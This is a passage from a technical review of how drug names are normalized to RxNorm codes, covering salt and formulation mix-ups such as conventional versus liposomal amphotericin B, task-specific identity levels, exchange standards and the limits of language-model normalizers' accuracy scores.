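Nagel and Nguyen describe a case of this error in a 42-year-old woman with a fungal infection of the breastbone. The senior infectious disease doctor specified "Ambisome" at 5 mg per kilogram, but a resident on the same team wrote only "amphotericin B". The surgical team ordered the conventional drug at the liposomal dose. The ordering system had no alert for the mistake, the pharmacist didn't know the difference between the products, and the nurse didn't recognize the woman's shaking and vomiting as a reaction to the infusion.

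Staff discovered the mistake the next morning. The woman had an acute kidney injury, which later subsided, and spent three extra days in the hospital. She was afraid to take amphotericin again, so she went home on a drug less suitable for her infection. Nagel and Nguyen call the dose a fivefold overdose. It was five times the lower end of the conventional range and 3.3 times the upper end.

An agent that turned "Ambisome" into the ingredient code would repeat the resident's omission. Setting a useful dose limit for that code would also be difficult. A limit of 1.5 mg per kilogram would block every normal order for AmBisome, while a limit of 6 would have let this overdose through. The alert that Nagel and Nguyen recommend works only if the system records which formulation the doctor ordered.

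Other organizations have changed drug labels or on-screen ordering options. In 2010, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, reported in *Parenteral amphotericin B* that Fungizone packages would carry the words "STOP! Verify product name and dosage" and the 1.5 mg limit. The MHRA later reminded staff to use both the full generic name and the brand name. After a similar mix-up, a California hospital removed the intravenous order option for the conventional drug from its computer system, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

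RxNorm keeps this distinction at some levels. NDCList's *Amphotericin B liposome* page lists "amphotericin B liposomal" as a precise ingredient, even though it is not a salt or isomer. The full product name also includes "liposomal". But a less specific entry, NDCList's *Amphotericin B Injection [AmBisome]*, omits it, so only the brand name shows that the drug is liposomal. If a program removed the brand name, it would be left with "Amphotericin B Injection".

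### A harmless collapse: amlodipine besylate and amlodipine mesylate

Amlodipine besylate and amlodipine mesylate tablets both state their strength as the amount of amlodipine, so a patient who switches from a 5 mg besylate tablet to a 5 mg mesylate tablet gets the same dose. Both release the drug promptly, and patients take either one once a day. The salts separate into their parts in the digestive tract, so the same amlodipine enters the blood.

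In an application for a generic, European Union law treats different salts of a drug as the same active substance unless they differ significantly in safety or efficacy. The FDA is stricter and requires a generic to contain the same salt, but that doesn't mean every change of salt would harm a patient.

An agent loses almost nothing by coding both salts as amlodipine when it checks doses, checks interactions or lists a patient's current medicines. It should still keep the original name in case it has to report exactly what was in the tablet, for example after an allergic reaction.

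Coding two salts as their parent ingredient is harmless only if the products also match in basis of strength, speed of release and route. The amlodipine tablets match in all three. Metoprolol tartrate and succinate share a basis of strength but release the drug at different speeds. An agent can check these properties on the labels before it treats two forms as equivalent.

### Which codes separate the pairs

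The ingredient code (IN) is the same for both forms in every pair. The precise ingredient (PIN) distinguishes them, but sometimes only because one form has a PIN and the other uses the ingredient code. The clinical drug (SCD) distinguishes the forms in most of the pairs whose products need different handling.

| Pair | Does IN merge them? | Does PIN separate them? | Does SCD separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
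| Phenytoin and phenytoin sodium | Yes | Partly: only the salt has a PIN | Yes |
| Metoprolol tartrate and succinate | Yes (6918) | Yes: succinate is 221124 | Yes |
| Penicillin G potassium and benzathine | Yes | Yes: benzathine is 7982 | Yes |
| Colistin base and colistimethate sodium | Yes | Partly: the salt is 48305 | No: both describe one vial |
| Conventional and liposomal amphotericin B | Yes (732) | Partly: the liposomal form is 236594 | Yes |
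| Amlodipine besylate and mesylate | Yes (17767) | Yes: besylate is 104416 | No, for tablets of equal strength |

An agent can recognize a salt from the salt's own code, but it can't be sure that an ingredient code means the parent form. For instance, a program that treats the ingredient code for phenytoin as proof of the free acid would use the wrong conversion for some patients on capsules.

The SCD name omits the salt for both colistimethate and amlodipine, but the omission is dangerous only for colistimethate. An amlodipine dose is measured as the same substance whichever salt is in the tablet, whereas a doctor may have written a colistimethate dose for a substance other than the one in RxNorm's name. The agent therefore has to store which substance the ordered dose refers to, along with the product code.

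Broader product entries can combine salts that narrower entries separate. NDCList's *RxNorm 1164764* page, for a group of injectable penicillin G products, lists strengths of the benzathine and procaine salts together. An agent that retrieves this group can confirm that the drug is injectable, but not whether it may be given intravenously.

### How often such errors happen

No reliable rate exists for any of these mix-ups, because the published warnings give neither the number of errors nor the number of times staff ordered or gave the drug. The colistimethate alert drew on ISMP's voluntary reporting program, which receives only errors that somebody notices and chooses to report. The penicillin warning is also based on deaths reported after the drug was on the market.

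Most of the detailed evidence on amphotericin B comes from case reports. Accounts of fatal overdoses go back to at least 1991, and one from 2005 describes a patient who received the conventional drug instead of a lipid formulation. These reports show that the error can kill, but a hospital can't use them to estimate its own risk.

Some errors probably go unnoticed because their effects resemble ordinary side effects. Nagel and Nguyen cite infusion reactions in 30% to 72% of patients on conventional amphotericin B and kidney damage in up to 53%. Those figures are for adverse reactions, not medication errors. A nurse who sees chills in a patient on this drug has little reason to suspect that the patient was given the wrong product.

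For phenytoin and metoprolol, the evidence is instead mainly pharmacology and dosing instructions, which make the consequences of a wrong switch predictable but don't show how many patients have been harmed by one. Metoprolol is used far more often than colistimethate, so even a small error rate could affect many people, though most errors would be less severe.

The documented errors with colistimethate and amphotericin B also began with people reading or writing an ambiguous order. None of the reports attributes an error to a program that replaced a specific code with the code for its parent ingredient, so they can't show how often a language model would make the same mistake.

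## Which level each medication task needs

Metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate can share a code in an allergy check but not in a prescription, so any rule for merging codes has to specify which tasks it applies to.

This section uses the following test: a program may merge two codes for a task only if every decision in that task comes out the same for both. Let *d*(*x*, *p*) be the correct decision for code *x* and patient *p*. Codes *a* and *b* pass the test if

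*d*(*a*, *p*) = *d*(*b*, *p*) for every patient *p*.

The level of drug identity a program needs for the antipsychotic haloperidol depends on the task. One injectable form, haloperidol lactate, works quickly, while the other, haloperidol decanoate, is an ester that doctors inject about once a month. An allergy check can merge the two, because it should warn about both if a patient has had a severe reaction to haloperidol, but a program that schedules the next injection has to distinguish them.

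An agent that uses one stored code for both tasks has to store the two forms separately, because the more demanding task needs that distinction. It can still treat them as one when it runs the allergy check.

### SNOMED CT's criterion

SNOMED CT's editors ask whether a salt or other modification is clinically significant, meaning it has a practical, demonstrable effect on the patient's treatment and condition. SNOMED International's *Ingredient Substance Attributes* gives the example of a modification that changes the drug's potency and therefore the dose. The editors usually leave salts and esters out of the active ingredient but keep some modifications, such as liposomal forms.

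This criterion gives one answer for the whole terminology, while the merging test can give a different answer for each task. SNOMED International lists haloperidol as the active ingredient of products that contain the decanoate or the lactate. This grouping helps find every patient on haloperidol but is too broad for scheduling injections. Comparing potency alone would also miss the difference between penicillin G potassium and penicillin G benzathine. Doctors can order both in the same number of units, but only the potassium salt may be given intravenously.

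SNOMED CT also lets a program choose how much to merge. For the steroid dexamethasone, it distinguishes three descriptions of a product:

| Description | Forms that fit |
|---|---|
| Contains dexamethasone only | Dexamethasone or any modified form, such as the phosphate, acetate or palmitate |
| Contains dexamethasone phosphate only | Dexamethasone phosphate or dexamethasone sodium phosphate |
| Contains dexamethasone phosphate precisely | Dexamethasone phosphate, but not its sodium salt |

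"Only" means that the product has no other active ingredient.

### The case for the parent ingredient

Converting drugs to their ingredients prevents missed matches. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider, 2015) compared two public lists of drug interactions. Both included the interaction between the stomach drug omeprazole and clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. But DrugBank listed the salt, clopidogrel bisulfate, and NDF-RT, a terminology from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, listed clopidogrel. A program comparing the original codes would have treated these as different interactions, so the researchers first converted every precise ingredient, such as clopidogrel bisulfate, to its ingredient.

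The rules also become simpler. If one drug has *m* forms and another has *n*, a complete list at the salt level needs *m* × *n* entries for a single interaction. DrugBank, for example, had separate records for the antipsychotic zuclopenthixol, its acetate and its decanoate, so an interaction with a drug that has two forms would need six entries instead of one. If an editor forgets one of the six, the user gets no warning for that pair and may assume that it is safe.

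Merging salts removed few interactions. In NDF-RT, it eliminated 60 of 9,452, or 0.6%. For DrugBank, Peters and colleagues report 518 eliminated interactions in the text, but their table shows a drop of only 210, from 11,762 to 11,552. The share is about 4.4% or 1.8%, depending on which figure is right.

The two lists disagreed far more about which drugs interact. Even after the merging, they shared only 2,801 interactions, which was 30% of NDF-RT's list and 24% of DrugBank's. Each covered just under 60% of 360 critical interactions that an expert panel had selected, while a commercial source covered 91%. For a developer of an interaction checker, the choice of source therefore probably matters more than the treatment of salts. The panel's own list supports the ingredient level, since all 86 drugs on it were RxNorm ingredients. (NDF-RT stopped providing interactions in November 2014, so the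 counts are historical.)

Another reason for researchers who study side effects to combine a drug's salts is that pooling reports makes rare events easier to detect. Suppose a safety team investigates a side effect only after three reports. Two reports each for metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate would not trigger an investigation if counted separately, but four reports for metoprolol would.

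The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) collects reports of suspected side effects without standardizing the drug names. *Aioli* (Parry, Pera and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that maps these names to RxNorm and to an extension for drugs sold outside the United States. The program removes punctuation, doses and routes from each name, then looks for a match among RxNorm's names and synonyms. If it finds none, it uses other information, including the active-ingredient field, European brand names, the drug's FDA application number and a handmade list of 422 names. It then converts the match to a single ingredient or a combination of ingredients.

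Aioli mapped 94.1% of 59.7 million drug records, compared with 90.4% for the system it extends. Common names raise the 94.1% figure because each repetition counts. Aioli mapped 80.3% of the 4.2 million distinct records.

Two reviewers checked 122 randomly chosen records to see how many codes were right, which those percentages don't measure. Aioli had mapped 115 of the records, and the reviewers judged 106 of those codes correct, which is 92.2% of the mapped records and 87% of the whole sample. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 92.2% runs from about 86% to 96%.

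The errors include some of the best evidence against always choosing the most specific code. In five of the nine, the ingredient was right but the code included dosage information that the report didn't contain. If the reviewers had judged only the ingredient, accuracy would have been 96.5%. Some errors would have remained at the ingredient level. Aioli coded isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina, as isosorbide, a diuretic, and it confused isophane insulin with faster-acting regular insulin.

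Parry and colleagues also mapped the records to ATC, the World Health Organization's classification of drugs by use. Choosing an ATC code often requires knowing more than the ingredient. Finasteride has one code at the low dose for hair loss and another at the higher dose for an enlarged prostate. Timolol has different codes as a tablet for the heart and as eye drops for glaucoma. Aioli mapped 80.4% of the records to a single ATC code, about 8.2 million fewer than it mapped to RxNorm. Some of the gap came from missing entries in a conversion table, and some from reports that were too vague. A task that requires details beyond the ingredient can't use records that lack them.

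### When pooling hides a difference

A common statistic for side effects is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all others. If *a* reports about the drug mention the event and *b* don't, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for other drugs, then

PRR = (*a* / (*a* + *b*)) / (*c* / (*c* + *d*)).

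Pooling two forms of a drug gives a ratio somewhere between their separate ones. Conventional amphotericin B is harder on the kidneys than the liposomal product. In a hypothetical database, 60 of 200 reports about the conventional drug mention kidney damage, as do 40 of 400 about the liposomal drug and 5,000 of 100,000 about everything else. The ratios are

conventional: (60 / 200) / (5,040 / 100,400) ≈ 6.0

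liposomal: (40 / 400) / (5,060 / 100,200) ≈ 2.0

both pooled: (100 / 600) / (5,000 / 100,000) ≈ 3.3.

An analyst who has only the pooled ratio would underestimate the signal for one product and overestimate it for the other.

*Exploring adverse drug events at the class level* (Winnenburg, Sorbello and Bodenreider, 2015) found a real example of this effect in published articles, though for a class of drugs rather than a group of salts. The fluoroquinolone antibiotics had a strong combined signal for tendon injuries, but only 8 of the 14 drugs showed it individually. The signal for muscle disease with statins, however, appeared for every drug in the class.

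The same could happen with the salts of one drug. But Winnenburg and colleagues converted precise ingredients to ingredients before counting anything, so their results can't show whether it did. Their automatic test for differences would also be hard to reuse for salts, because it needs groups of at least four and few drugs have that many salts. A sensible compromise is to look for signals at the ingredient level, then split the reports by salt or formulation where that information is recorded.

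### Levels for eight tasks

The table applies the merging test to common medication tasks.

| Task | Level to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy check | Ingredient, with the reported form kept in the record | The base drug usually causes the reaction, but the other part of a salt can |
| Interaction check | Ingredient and route | Most listed interactions assume that the drug circulates in the blood |
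| Duplicate therapy | Active moiety, then drug class | Two ingredient codes can lead to the same active drug in the body |
| Adverse-event statistics | Ingredient, then salt or formulation | Pooling reveals rare events, and splitting helps find their source |
| Dose calculation | Clinical drug, precise ingredient and basis of strength | The same number of milligrams can mean different amounts |
| Ordering | Clinical drug or its branded version | The pharmacist needs the strength and dose form |
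| Dispensing | National Drug Code (NDC) | It identifies the package and leads to its label |
| Cross-border transfer | Exact substance, dose form, route, and strength with its basis | Countries don't share product codes |

The ingredient isn't enough for an allergy check on penicillin G procaine. Procaine is a local anesthetic, and some patients react to it and not to the penicillin. If an agent records such a reaction under penicillin G, the patient may be refused penicillins for years, and nobody gets a warning about procaine.

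Interaction checks need the route of administration because a cream or eye drop often puts little of the drug into the blood. For this reason, Peters and colleagues left out topical drugs when they tested the NDF-RT and DrugBank interaction lists on a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C., area. Of the remaining 35.5 million pairs of drugs prescribed together, NDF-RT would have flagged 808,285 and DrugBank 1,170,693.

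They could exclude the topical drugs only because the prescriptions had product codes. For the rest, they reduced each product to its ingredient just before the comparison:

24-hour diltiazem hydrochloride 360 mg capsule → diltiazem hydrochloride → diltiazem.

If the pharmacies had stored only "diltiazem", the match would have worked just as well, but nobody could have removed the creams and eye drops from the data. So a task that compares ingredients can still depend on a more detailed record.

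The ingredient level can be too narrow for checking duplicate therapy. RxNorm lists fosphenytoin, a prodrug of phenytoin, as a separate ingredient from phenytoin, so a search for repeated ingredients won't flag a patient who receives both. SNOMED CT has the same limitation. SNOMED International's *Concepts Representing a Substance or its Modifications* explains that the link from a modified substance to its base generally doesn't apply to prodrugs. The FDA's active moiety does connect the two drugs.

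To match the antidepressants citalopram and escitalopram, a check needs a still broader group, such as their shared ATC class, N06AB. A class check will also flag some combinations that doctors choose on purpose. Doctors may also intend a patient to take two forms of the same drug. For example, a patient who starts haloperidol decanoate injections may continue the tablets until the injections take full effect. If the alert includes the forms, the doctor can recognize this at once.

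Dose calculation sometimes needs both the salt and the base. SNOMED International gives the example of a haloperidol decanoate injection whose strength is 250 mg of haloperidol per 5 mL. An agent needs "haloperidol" to interpret the milligrams and "decanoate" to know how long the injection's effect lasts.

Even a complete product code doesn't give a patient's dose. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a list of clot-prevention drugs that left out some RxNorm codes because one unit of the product was too weak to be effective. But patients can take several tablets at once, so CMS advises developers of quality measures to include every strength that might make up an effective dose. An agent should multiply the strength by the number of units taken before it judges whether a dose is too low.

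Ordering and dispensing need different levels of drug identity because a doctor can usually leave the choice of manufacturer and package to the pharmacist. Once the pharmacist has filled the order, the NDC matters for recalls, billing and finding out which salt the patient received.

### What exchange standards allow

Standards for exchanging records limit which codes an agent can send. US Core, now at version 9.0.0, is a set of minimum requirements for sharing American health records. HL7's *US Core MedicationRequest Profile* requires an order to use an RxNorm code from the "Medication Clinical Drug" list if one fits, and allows the sender to add an NDC.

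An older version of the list allowed eight RxNorm term types: clinical and branded drugs, packs, and broader entries for a drug and its dose form. It excluded ingredients and precise ingredients. The current list also includes brand names, and HL7 (2024) notes that these usually can't be prescribed without a strength and dose form. A code can therefore pass the standard's check and still be too vague for a pharmacist to fill the order.

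Standards for prices and insurance coverage are stricter. HL7's *CARIN RTPBC prescribable product code value set*, part of a draft standard for checking what a patient will pay, allows NDCs as well as RxNorm codes, but the RxNorm codes must specify the name, strength and dose form. This limits them to clinical drugs, branded drugs, and generic and branded packs. HL7's *SemanticDrugVS*, a list for exchanging insurers' drug formularies, has the same four RxNorm types. US pharmacies receive electronic prescriptions through another standard, NCPDP SCRIPT, so an agent that sends prescriptions has to meet its requirements separately.

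The rules for recording allergies now allow more levels of drug identity. HL7's *Common drug substances for allergy and intolerance documentation* (2024) allowed only ingredients and combinations of ingredients. The March 2026 list adds precise ingredients and brand names, according to HL7 (2026), and HL7's *US Core AllergyIntolerance Profile* now uses this list. An agent can record a reaction to penicillin G procaine under that name. A brand name is also useful when the patient may have reacted to an inactive ingredient, such as a dye.

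Older records will keep their ingredient codes, so for some time an agent will find both ingredient and precise ingredient codes. When it looks for a match, it should convert precise ingredients to ingredients without changing the stored codes. Some official lists still use only ingredients. One example is the eCQI Resource Center's *ACE Inhibitor or ARB or ARNI Ingredient*, which quality measures use to find patients who can't take certain heart and blood-pressure drugs.

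### When the law counts two salts as the same

European and American regulators start from opposite assumptions about salts. Under Article 10(2)(b) of EU Directive 2001/83/EC, European regulators presume that different salts, esters or isomers of a drug are the same active substance. If the forms differ significantly in safety or efficacy, the company must supply additional evidence. In the United States, the FDA's Orange Book, which lists approved drugs and shows which products can replace each other, classifies products with different salts of the same drug as "pharmaceutical alternatives", which can't be rated therapeutically equivalent.

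The European and American rules serve different decisions, so they don't contradict each other. The European article determines how much evidence a company has to submit, and each member country decides what its pharmacists may substitute. Orange Book ratings help American pharmacists decide whether they may replace one product with another.

Under the merging test, an agent that proposes substitutions has to identify which country's rules apply, and it can't use RxNorm to settle the legal question. Tablets of amlodipine besylate and amlodipine mesylate could share a clinical drug code even though the FDA wouldn't rate them as equivalent, so the agent should look up the specific products in the Orange Book. The European category doesn't match RxNorm's ingredient level either, because the directive includes isomers while RxNorm treats citalopram and escitalopram as separate ingredients.

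### Records that cross a border

Hospitals and researchers in many countries convert their data to the OMOP Common Data Model, a shared format for studying health records. Its standard drug vocabulary is RxNorm plus the extension that Aioli also uses. The extension contains about 1.9 million entries, compared with just over 200,000 in RxNorm.

*Semiautomatic mapping of a national drug terminology to standardised OMOP drug concepts* (Katsch, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) matched Austria's register of medicines to these vocabularies. Earlier mappings relied on ATC codes and reached only the ingredient. The new method started with the ingredient, then used the dose form, brand, strength and package size to find a narrower match. It mapped 18,390 of 19,273 entries (95.4%), and 73.65% of the entries reached a more specific level.

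A more specific target didn't necessarily include the salt. OMOP has a class for precise ingredients, but Katsch and colleagues used ingredients and various kinds of product as their targets, so a salt remains visible only if it is in the product's name. One of their examples is "Penicillin G 59.4 MG/ML Injectable Solution", which includes a strength and a dose form but no salt. That name is enough to count patients who received penicillin G, but a nurse couldn't tell from it whether the injection may go into a vein.

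Hydrates can disappear as well. The Austrian ingredient "Zinksulfat-Heptahydrat" became RxNorm's "zinc sulfate", without the seven molecules of water. For a study of who takes zinc, the change makes no difference. It matters if another program uses the code to calculate a dose. With molar masses of 65.38 for zinc, 287.56 for the heptahydrate and 161.47 for zinc sulfate without water, 100 mg of each contains

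heptahydrate: 100 × (65.38 / 287.56) ≈ 22.7 mg of zinc

without water: 100 × (65.38 / 161.47) ≈ 40.5 mg of zinc.

A program that took the new name literally would overestimate the amount of zinc by 78%. A record that a doctor abroad will use to treat the patient should include a code for the exact substance, such as its UNII, and specify which substance the strength measures.

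## How language-model normalizers choose a level, and what their scores show

Developers usually choose a normalizer's identity level before its language model processes any drug names. If the program can return only ingredient codes, it drops the salt even when the model has recognized it. Such a program's accuracy score measures how often it gets the ingredient right.

### From a drug name to an ingredient in RxMap

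RxMap (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) is a free web tool for coding medication lists in research. It is designed to return RxNorm codes for single ingredients (IN) or combinations of ingredients (MIN). It can't return a precise ingredient, the level at which RxNorm keeps most salts.

The program first deletes any text in parentheses, tidies the spaces and converts the name to capitals. Deleting the text in parentheses can remove useful detail. For example, one name in the published sample ends in "(EENT)", a common abbreviation for eyes, ears, nose and throat, and nothing else in the name shows where the patient used the drug.

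RxMap then looks for a similar name with RxNorm's approximate matching, which compares sets of words. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose the name is "METOPROLOL SUCC". The two closest entries would score

metoprolol: 1 / 2 = 0.50

metoprolol succinate: 1 / 3 ≈ 0.33.

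On this measure alone, the ingredient is the closer match, although the writer clearly meant the salt. RxNorm standardizes words before comparing them, so it may handle this abbreviation correctly, but shortening a salt's name can make a match to the parent ingredient more likely.

After RxMap finds an entry, it follows RxNorm's default links up to an ingredient or a combination. Even a perfect match to an entry for morphine hydrochloride would therefore end at morphine. The answer key that Korpela and colleagues used for scoring also maps "MORPHINE HYDROCHLORIDE" to morphine (7052).

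Next, a language model gets the name and lists the generic names of the active ingredients. Its prompt includes the fuzzy-match result and an instruction to disregard it if it conflicts with the name. RxMap compares the two lists and attaches a confidence label.

| Result of the comparison | Confidence label |
|---|---|
| The lists are identical | High |
| They become identical once RxMap converts each name to its RxNorm ingredient | Moderate |
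| They still differ, so RxMap matches parts of the model's list | Low |

In an example from Korpela and colleagues, one list contains acetylsalicylic acid and codeine, and the other contains aspirin and codeine phosphate. At the moderate level, RxMap converts both lists to aspirin and codeine, so they match. This resolves a harmless difference between two names for aspirin, but it also discards a real difference between codeine and codeine phosphate.

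For a low-confidence match, RxMap looks for the largest group of ingredients that has its own RxNorm code, removes that group from the list and repeats the search with the rest. For example, Loestrin Fe is a birth-control pack that contains two hormones, ethinyl estradiol and norethindrone, and iron tablets made with ferrous fumarate. If no single code covers all three ingredients, RxMap can code the hormones as a combination (384410) and the iron separately (24941), which matches the answer key. The norethindrone in Loestrin is an ester, norethindrone acetate, and the result omits the acetate even though it specifies the fumarate.

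The confidence label measures agreement about ingredients and isn't a probability. Korpela and colleagues suggest that users who need chemical detail review the low-confidence matches first. That helps with errors in splitting combinations, but it would miss the morphine and codeine examples because a salt can disappear from a high-confidence match without the lists disagreeing.

### RxMap's scores

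Korpela and colleagues tested RxMap on 22,624 different medication names from a US survey of medical spending and on 1,363 from HIV research cohorts. Their main measure was F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of returned codes that are correct) with recall (the share of codes in the answer key that RxMap found).

| Program | F1, survey names | F1, HIV cohorts |
|---|---|---|
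| RxNorm-OHDSI, an earlier rule-based program | 0.240 | 0.720 |
| RxMap's fuzzy matching alone | 0.859 | 0.896 |
| RxMap with GPT-5 nano | 0.906 | 0.919 |
| RxMap with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.966 | 0.956 |

The language model clearly improves on fuzzy matching, which often failed on misspellings such as "BENZONATE" and cut-off names such as "SULFAMET" that a model can usually complete. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from early 2025, each name took about 3.7 seconds and cost about $0.0002. Gemini's gain over fuzzy matching on the survey names (0.107) was more than twice GPT-5 nano's (0.047), although Korpela and colleagues conclude that the results don't depend much on the model. A developer who switches models should therefore repeat the test.

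These scores are for what Korpela and colleagues call the RxCUI level, meaning that the program had to return exactly the code in the key. That sounds like a test of the finest detail, but every code in the published sample of the key is for an ingredient or a combination. Their second measure, the ingredient level, breaks combinations into their parts and gives partial credit. If a program codes Advil PM as ibuprofen and diphenhydramine separately instead of as a combination, it fails on the first measure and passes on the second. Neither measure tests salts of ordinary drugs. (On the second measure, the text gives 0.874 for fuzzy matching and the table gives 0.832. The table's figure fits its own precision and recall.)

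Most of RxMap's errors occurred when it matched parts of a list. Korpela and colleagues found that it sometimes returned a general name instead of a specific one, such as vitamin D for cholecalciferol, or named an herbal supplement's active compound instead of the plant. It also chose the wrong salt form for some branded products. They attribute these errors to the flexibility that lets a model interpret misspellings but can also erase fine chemical distinctions.

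The ingredient-level test caught some incorrect salts, probably because RxNorm treats certain salts, such as potassium chloride and ferrous fumarate, as ingredients. The test can catch a program that returns potassium citrate for potassium chloride, but not one that returns morphine for morphine hydrochloride, because the answer key also gives morphine. Korpela and colleagues don't count the salt errors, and any count would cover only the salts that RxNorm lists as ingredients.

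### Why an ingredient-level key can't detect a lost salt

Suppose a test has 100 drug names. Forty specify a salt, and the other 60 give only the ingredient. Three programs identify every ingredient correctly and differ only in how they handle the salts. The scorer converts each answer to its ingredient before comparing it with the key.

| Answer for the 40 salts | Score with an ingredient-level key | Score with a key that keeps salts |
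|---|---|---|
| The parent ingredient | 100% | 60% |
| The correct salt | 100% | 100% |
| A wrong salt of the same drug | 100% | 60% |

The ingredient-level key can't distinguish the three. With *f* again standing for collapse to the parent ingredient, the scorer counts an answer as correct whenever

*f*(answer) = key.

Any salt of the right drug meets this condition. More test names would make the score more precise but would never reveal the difference.

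Without the conversion, the ingredient-level key is even less suitable for comparing these programs. An exact comparison would score the program that returned the correct salts at only 60%, because 40 of its codes are more specific than the key's and wouldn't match. Tuning a program to raise that score would train it to drop salts.

A researcher who wants to count patients on morphine needs the ingredient, and an F1 of 0.966 is good evidence that RxMap can identify it. Aioli, which also stops at ingredients, is useful for the same kind of work. Neither program's accuracy is evidence that an agent can write a prescription.

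A test can give separate credit for each level. In *Mapping Drug Terms via Integration of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Algorithm*, Kimura, Kawakami and colleagues matched Japanese medicines to RxNorm and its international extension. Their program retrieved 20 similar products and one ingredient, and a language model picked the best five. Two hospital pharmacists prepared the answer key. A candidate earned 8 points if the ingredient, dose and form all matched, 4 if the ingredient and either the dose or form matched, and 2 if only the ingredient matched.

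At least one of the five candidates was suitable in 90% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 94% with Mixtral 8x7b, both older models, compared with 64% for a method based on text similarity alone. On a stricter measure of agreement with the pharmacists' choices, Mixtral reached about 50%, so a score can depend heavily on what counts as a match. The grading also had no separate category for the salt, so a program could drop the salt without losing points if the pharmacists judged the ingredient leniently.

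### Doubtful entries in the answer key

Korpela and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen names, ten from each dataset, with their answers. Two of the survey answers look doubtful even at the ingredient level.

The key maps Lo/Ovral 28, a birth-control pill, to ethinyl estradiol and levonorgestrel. The product appears to contain norgestrel instead of levonorgestrel. Norgestrel is an equal mixture of levonorgestrel and its inactive mirror image, so a program that combined the key's answer with the strength on the package would overestimate the amount of levonorgestrel by a factor of two.

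If RxNorm treats norgestrel and levonorgestrel as separate ingredients, as it does with citalopram and escitalopram, the answer key's code is wrong under RxNorm's own rules, and a program that correctly returned norgestrel would lose a point. Korpela and colleagues mention "LO-OVRAL-28" among the names that fuzzy matching failed on, and they credit the language model with handling such names.

The other doubtful answer is for "DIPHEN-ATROP", which the key maps to diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, and atropine. The abbreviation also fits diphenoxylate and atropine, a combination for diarrhea. Henry, Xu and colleagues describe a tablet with 2.5 mg of diphenoxylate and 0.025 mg of atropine in *Large language models management of medications*. The key also gives diphenhydramine and atropine two separate codes, while it gives most combination products a single code. Diphenoxylate is therefore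 more likely, though the abbreviation alone doesn't prove which drug the survey recorded.

If both answers are wrong, that is two errors in ten survey names. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate of the whole survey key runs from about 2.5% to 56%. Even the low end is close to the 0.034 by which RxMap falls short of a perfect score. Some of the answers counted as RxMap's errors may therefore be correct, and some counted as correct may repeat a mistake in the key. To compare two good normalizers fairly, somebody would have to check the disputed answers against product labels.

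Other answers in the sample are correct at the ingredient level but omit the salt, dose form or strength. One name lists dextromethorphan HBr, doxylamine succinate and pseudoephedrine HCl, and the key drops all three salts. "DDAVP NASAL SPRAY*5ML" becomes desmopressin, a hormone that also comes as tablets with much larger doses. "ACETAM CODEINE #3" becomes acetaminophen and codeine, without the "#3" that indicates how much codeine is in the tablet.

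### Pipelines that discard detail on purpose

Developers of many research systems remove detail from drug entries before the main model runs. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) reduces each entry to a generic name, without the dose, route or frequency. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) follows RxNorm's links to an ingredient code, then records only whether each ingredient was present during a hospital stay. It found an ingredient for 72.1% of prescription records but only 41.1% of distinct names, and dropped the rest.

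Ingredients are a defensible choice for predicting readmissions, because a model with too many rare codes has little data on each. But if somebody reuses the cleaned data for a task that depends on the product, even a capable model can't learn from it that two salts have different schedules.

*AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) kept two levels, ingredient and brand. It used GPT-6 Luna, a current model, to extract side effects of diabetes and weight-loss drugs from Reddit posts and WebMD reviews. The program records the ingredient and adds the brand only if the writer named it. In 43.1% of the side-effect reports from Reddit, the writer named no drug. For those, the program left the brand blank and took the ingredient from the discussion group if the group covered only one.

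Storing brands let Xue and colleagues compare products that share an ingredient. Posts mentioned fatigue more often for Wegovy than for Ozempic, which both contain semaglutide, and more often for Zepbound than for Mounjaro, which both contain tirzepatide. This doesn't show that one brand causes more fatigue, because people use the brands for different purposes and choose what to write about. But if the program had stored only ingredients, nobody could have seen these differences or looked for their cause.

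Collapsing drug names to a more general level can lower a score when the answer key mixes levels. In *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of standardizing drug names from clinic notes against their project's own labels. Matching the names to public RxNorm synonyms gave 74.2% agreement on 5,360 mentions. Collapsing the matches in an ingredient-like way reduced agreement to 64.9%, a loss of about 495 mentions. Some of these labels were presumably more specific than an ingredient, but the key used the project's own names, so the drop isn't a count of lost salts.

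Jiang and colleagues also recorded 3,148 corrections to the labels, of which 27 (0.9%) involved a formulation or salt variant and 2,335 involved drug mentions that the program had missed. This suggests that other problems were far more common in these notes. The 0.9% isn't an error rate, because the team had selected rows likely to contain mistakes, and the records don't show whether people made the corrections independently. The model that proposed the drug names, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also had instructions to leave out dosage, route and frequency.

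Jiang and colleagues also compared the drug mentions in the notes with the patients' structured medication histories, and the match rate depended heavily on what they counted as a match. Only 16.7% of the mentions had an exact match from the same visit, but 90.2% had a match when they also accepted the same ingredient, the same broad drug category and records up to 30 days away. For the same visit, category matches alone added 38.1 percentage points, while ingredient matches added less than 0.1. A category match can pair two different drugs, so the 90.2% doesn't mean that the notes and the histories agree about what patients took.

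### Codes recalled from memory

RxMap looks up its codes in RxNorm. A language model that writes a code from memory has a harder task, because the digits of an RxCUI have no connection to the drug's name. Researchers have tested models on other medical codes, as described below, but no comparable test seems to exist for RxCUIs.

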